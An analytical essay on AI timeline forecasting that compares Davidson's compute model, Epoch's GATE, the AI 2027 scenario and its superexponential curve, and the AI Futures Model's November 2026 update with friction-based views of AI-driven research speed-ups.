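In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a "compute-centric" model in which AI automates a growing share of the economy's tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. Improvements in both let AI automate more tasks, and the returns attract more investment. One key parameter is the compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ calculations with the algorithms of 2020. The other is the ratio of that amount to the compute needed to train an AI that can do 20% of the tasks, which he put at 10,000.

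If effective compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) grew tenfold a year, crossing that gap would take four years. Feedback and extra investment shorten that time, and Davidson's median estimate was about three years. But his central run put the crossing around 2040, so the model predicted nothing unusual for 2023 to 2026.

Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, represents investment in more detail. Investors pay for compute, more effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The main parameters are the compute needed to automate each share of tasks and how easily automated work can replace the rest. GATE assumes that investors foresee the returns and act on them, so its standard runs have far more AI spending in the mid-2020s than occurred. This mismatch is a reason to doubt the assumption about investors, but it is little evidence about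 whether AI speeds up research.

Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model of software-driven growth starts when AI can do all AI research, and holds the supply of chips fixed. The outcome depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, how strongly better software leads to still better software, and how far software is from its limits. They estimated a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. No company has automated all of its research, so these estimates are untested.

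### AI 2027 and its built-in curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, made many more near-term predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI assistants make a leading laboratory's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. AI takes over coding in March 2027 and the rest of AI research within months.

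The 50% speedup applies only to algorithmic progress. If half of all progress comes from extra compute, which the assistants don't affect, overall progress would be only 1.25 times as fast.

One of the forecasts behind the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding. In its superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, the one after that takes 4.9, and the infinite series adds up to 60 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, whatever its starting value.

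Ten doublings on this curve take 39 months and twenty take 53. A starting horizon a thousand times shorter would therefore add ten doublings but delay the forecast date by only 14 months, compared with five years if the doubling time stayed at six months. The superexponential forecast depends very little on the starting horizon, which METR had measured. It depends a great deal on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and nobody had measured that rate.

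The blogger titotal made this criticism in 2025, arguing that the forecasters had built the acceleration into the curve instead of learning it from the data. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the curve on conceptual grounds, mainly the infinite-horizon argument. In doing so, he in effect conceded titotal's point about the data. The scenario was also mostly finished before METR published its chart, so its dates can't have come from the chart.

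By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of forecasts based on the time horizon: no one knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, and experts disagree so much about the curvature that their predictions can differ vastly.

The curve also did badly in its first test. METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A reader responding to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year. One of the scenario's authors replied elsewhere that the line was a simplified version of their model but that it was reasonable to judge them by it. In April 2026 METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was still three hours. The line took nine months to reach four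 hours, and real models hadn't reached it after twelve, so progress on this measure ran at less than three-quarters of the predicted pace. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between.

Another reader in the same discussion checked SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In the scenario, the best score reaches 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best score had risen from about 64% at publication to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

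### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own predictions and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress that took 13 months in the scenario would take 20 months in reality. If that pace held, takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. A note added in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%.

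The average hides large differences between measures. Company revenue was ahead of the scenario, but AI's uplift to research, the measure most relevant to feedback, was at only 17% of the predicted pace. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a co-author of the scenario explained that this figure was so low mainly because the team had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was rising.

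An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a forecast had uplift rising from 1.10 to 1.30 over ten months, while actual uplift rose from 1.00 to 1.134. The forecast passed 1.134 after 1.7 months, so the measured pace is 17%. But the actual gain of 0.134 is 67% of the predicted gain of 0.20.

The scenario started from the wrong level because it predated METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project acknowledged that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

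This grading is useful evidence against the scenario's dates but much weaker evidence against its mechanism, because most of the graded measures would have risen over those months with or without a feedback loop. Revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 could have matched the scenario perfectly even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group replaced its earlier models with a single one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing promising experiments and interpreting their results), and then drives an intelligence explosion. More effective compute makes AI better at both coding and research taste, and the automated work increases effective compute by improving algorithms.

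The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than all of its human software engineers. The original version of the model used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute that this milestone requires. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation.

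The forecast dates then began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the project added two more ways to set the required compute, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it prefers, on coding uplift.

The uplift method extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess doubles every six months, their speed rises to 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times normal over two years. The method avoids having to interpret a time horizon of a month or a year, but it relies on estimates of uplift, which have been among the least reliable data in the field.

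The August model also made a prediction that observers could check within three months. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

### The November surprise

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded on 10 November that this unlikely speed-up had probably happened. It derived the figure of 1.7 from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

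Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, staff would need to be about 2.6 times as productive.

The group calculates that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches that speed-up about 24 months after publication, and METR's estimate came after 19 months, so progress was at roughly 125% of the scenario's pace. The group's own grading had found 65% to 75%.

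The two results can both be right, because the grading mostly covers how capable and profitable AI has become, while the November comparison covers how much AI speeds up research. If capability is behind the scenario and the research speed-up is ahead of it, each gain in capability must be helping researchers more than the scenario assumed. That would be important evidence of stronger feedback. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high, or it may be right for Anthropic's easily checked tasks but too high for research in general.

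The more reliable METR's estimate is, the more it should move someone who believed the August model. If METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time when it was real and 15% of the time when it wasn't, a forecaster who had given it a 4% chance should raise that to 18%. If METR would report it falsely only 5% of the time, she should raise it to 40%. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up from AI alone would be only about 1.2, which would be less surprising under the August model.

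The six forecasters shifted their views much further than that, partly because they had never relied on their model alone and partly because of other evidence. All now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of it before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a post quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

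### How the authors reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations. The next table gives the results.

| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation ratings | The trend in who does the work continues | Late 2027 |
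| Uplift per ECI point | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out further acceleration from automation, yet two of them still give 2027. The arrival of a very capable AI researcher in late 2027 would therefore not show that the feedback loop had compounded, since progress at the current pace could also produce one.

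The extrapolations have the same weaknesses as the data they use. For example, Globaia lists Anthropic's ratings of the share of research work that Claude led from March to August 2026 as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. Two of the five monthly increases account for two-thirds of the rise. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully automated, so the forecast extends a trend in partly automated work to full automation.

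The earliest date comes from running an existing model many times with different parameter values and keeping the runs that matched METR's estimate. Such runs were rare, so they tend to have unusual parameters. In the median matching run, AI's research taste already equaled that of a median researcher in September 2026. Laboratories could test this claim. Anthropic's staff gave some reason to doubt it when they described AI to METR as mainly an assistant, but an AI could have reasonable taste and still fail to carry out a long project.

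The forecast date also depends on when the speed-up arrived. A second filter, which also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, gave a later date. Going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is already fast, because the excess over 1 grows 3.5-fold in six months. The runs that matched only the November figure typically rose even faster. If much of the acceleration came as a jump in late 2025 or with Claude Mythos Preview, AI's contribution may have grown more slowly than in the runs that pass either filter, and the forecast should be later still.

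The search for what went wrong with the August model, self-described as highly preliminary, reached no strong conclusions. A model that has just made a wrong prediction can still be useful, but selecting the runs that match an observation doesn't test the model again. The next test is whether the selected runs predict the scores and speed-ups of 2027.

### Forecasts that include more friction

Other writers expect AI to help with research without causing an intelligence explosion. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls this "lossy self-improvement". He argues that models help to build their successors, but friction reduces the gain from each round, so progress stays closer to linear.

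METR's central estimate is compatible with Lambert's view, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace to 1.8 times the original before levelling off. The estimate would be evidence against his view only if the pace kept climbing.

A commenter on Interconnects, who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, gave the opposing argument as a reading of *AI 2027*. In this reading, AI could plausibly automate research engineering fully within a few years. People without AI help might then need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If automated engineers made research five times as fast, the work would take about one year.

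Much of the disagreement is about that factor of five. Under Greenblatt's rule, with compute fixed, speeding up research fivefold would take about 19 times as much effective labour. Automated engineers might supply that, since a company can run many copies. But they might spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish or for people to choose among the results, which is the kind of friction Lambert has in mind.

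Economists make a related argument about cost. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit has cost more than the last. Using an economic model of recursive self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Ramez Naam adds that further acceleration would need exponentially more money and compute. Rising costs make a sustained explosion less likely, but Jones's model predicts them for any growing field, and a strong enough feedback loop could outweigh them.

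Naam, one of the more cautious forecasters, argued in September 2026 that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR's assessment is evidence against that claim for well-specified tasks at Anthropic. Naam's newer evidence from OpenAI's own research tasks still supports it for messier work, where he finds that the gap between real performance and *AI 2027*'s curve has grown every month.

*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by mid-2026, but the prediction also covers 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of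 2027. It sets no threshold for "meaningfully", so a 1.7-fold speed-up could be read as either confirming or contradicting the forecast.

### Why the record so far favours neither side

In both a compounding loop and a lossy one, AI would help researchers, the help would grow as models improve, and progress would be faster in 2026 than in 2024. The two differ in whether the acceleration continues, and a year of benchmark scores is too short to measure that.

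Forecasters who agree about benchmark progress can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it also notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders have longer timelines. Rising benchmark scores can't settle this kind of disagreement, but results on real research could.

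The November update also relies heavily on one source. It cites METR's report, much of which is redacted, as the biggest reason for its changed forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is much more worried, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

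thezvi takes a position between the two sides, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Since the friction view and the compounding view fit the record about equally well, that kind of uncertainty is easier to defend than a firm date.

### Two years of progress or five

The predictions diverge in 2027. If the pace stays at twice its earlier level, the year will bring about two years of progress at the rate of 2024 to mid-2025. If each gain speeds up the next, the year brings four to five years of progress at that rate in the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate, with a small chance of far more. This range comes from Globaia, which redrew the model's figures.

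Globaia also reports a slower scenario from the publication Scheme, which notes that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-improvement loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and the real speed-up is only 1.2- to 1.5-fold, Scheme forecasts superintelligence around 2030.

The table converts these possibilities to points on Anthropic's index, counting a year of progress at the old pace as 15 points. The compounding path starts 2027 at twice the old pace and doubles its pace every 5.7 months, which adds up to 4.5 years of old-pace progress that year. The third row uses the top of METR's range for the current pace.

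| Points gained in 2027 after | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1.35 times the old pace | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Steady at twice the old pace | 8 | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| Steady at three times the old pace | 11 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| Compounding from twice the old pace | 9 | 22 | 41 | 68 |

By the end of March, the compounding path is only 1.5 points ahead of the steady doubled pace, about the size of the random error in one score. By the end of June it is 7 points ahead, a gap that could be detected with several good scores. But by then it almost exactly matches a steady pace of three times the old rate. An observer who didn't know how fast Anthropic was moving at the start of the year could confuse the compounding path with that steady tripled pace until autumn.

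Comparing successive quarters avoids that problem. The gain is the same every quarter on the steady paths, but on the compounding path it goes from 9 points to 13, 19 and then 27. The 4-point rise in the gain between the first and second quarters is about as large as the random error when each quarter's figure comes from a single model. The comparison therefore needs either several models per quarter or most of the year's data.

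Anthropic's tests may also become too easy for its newest models before then, which would make a second apparent doubling of the pace hard to trust. Repeating METR's assessment in the spring and autumn, with the same questions about staff, compute and AI's share of the work, would provide a check that doesn't depend on the index.

Both forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development. If laboratories pause training or move staff and compute to safety work, 2027 could bring less than two years of progress even with strong feedback. Anyone scoring the forecasts would then need to know how long each pause lasted and how much research continued during it.
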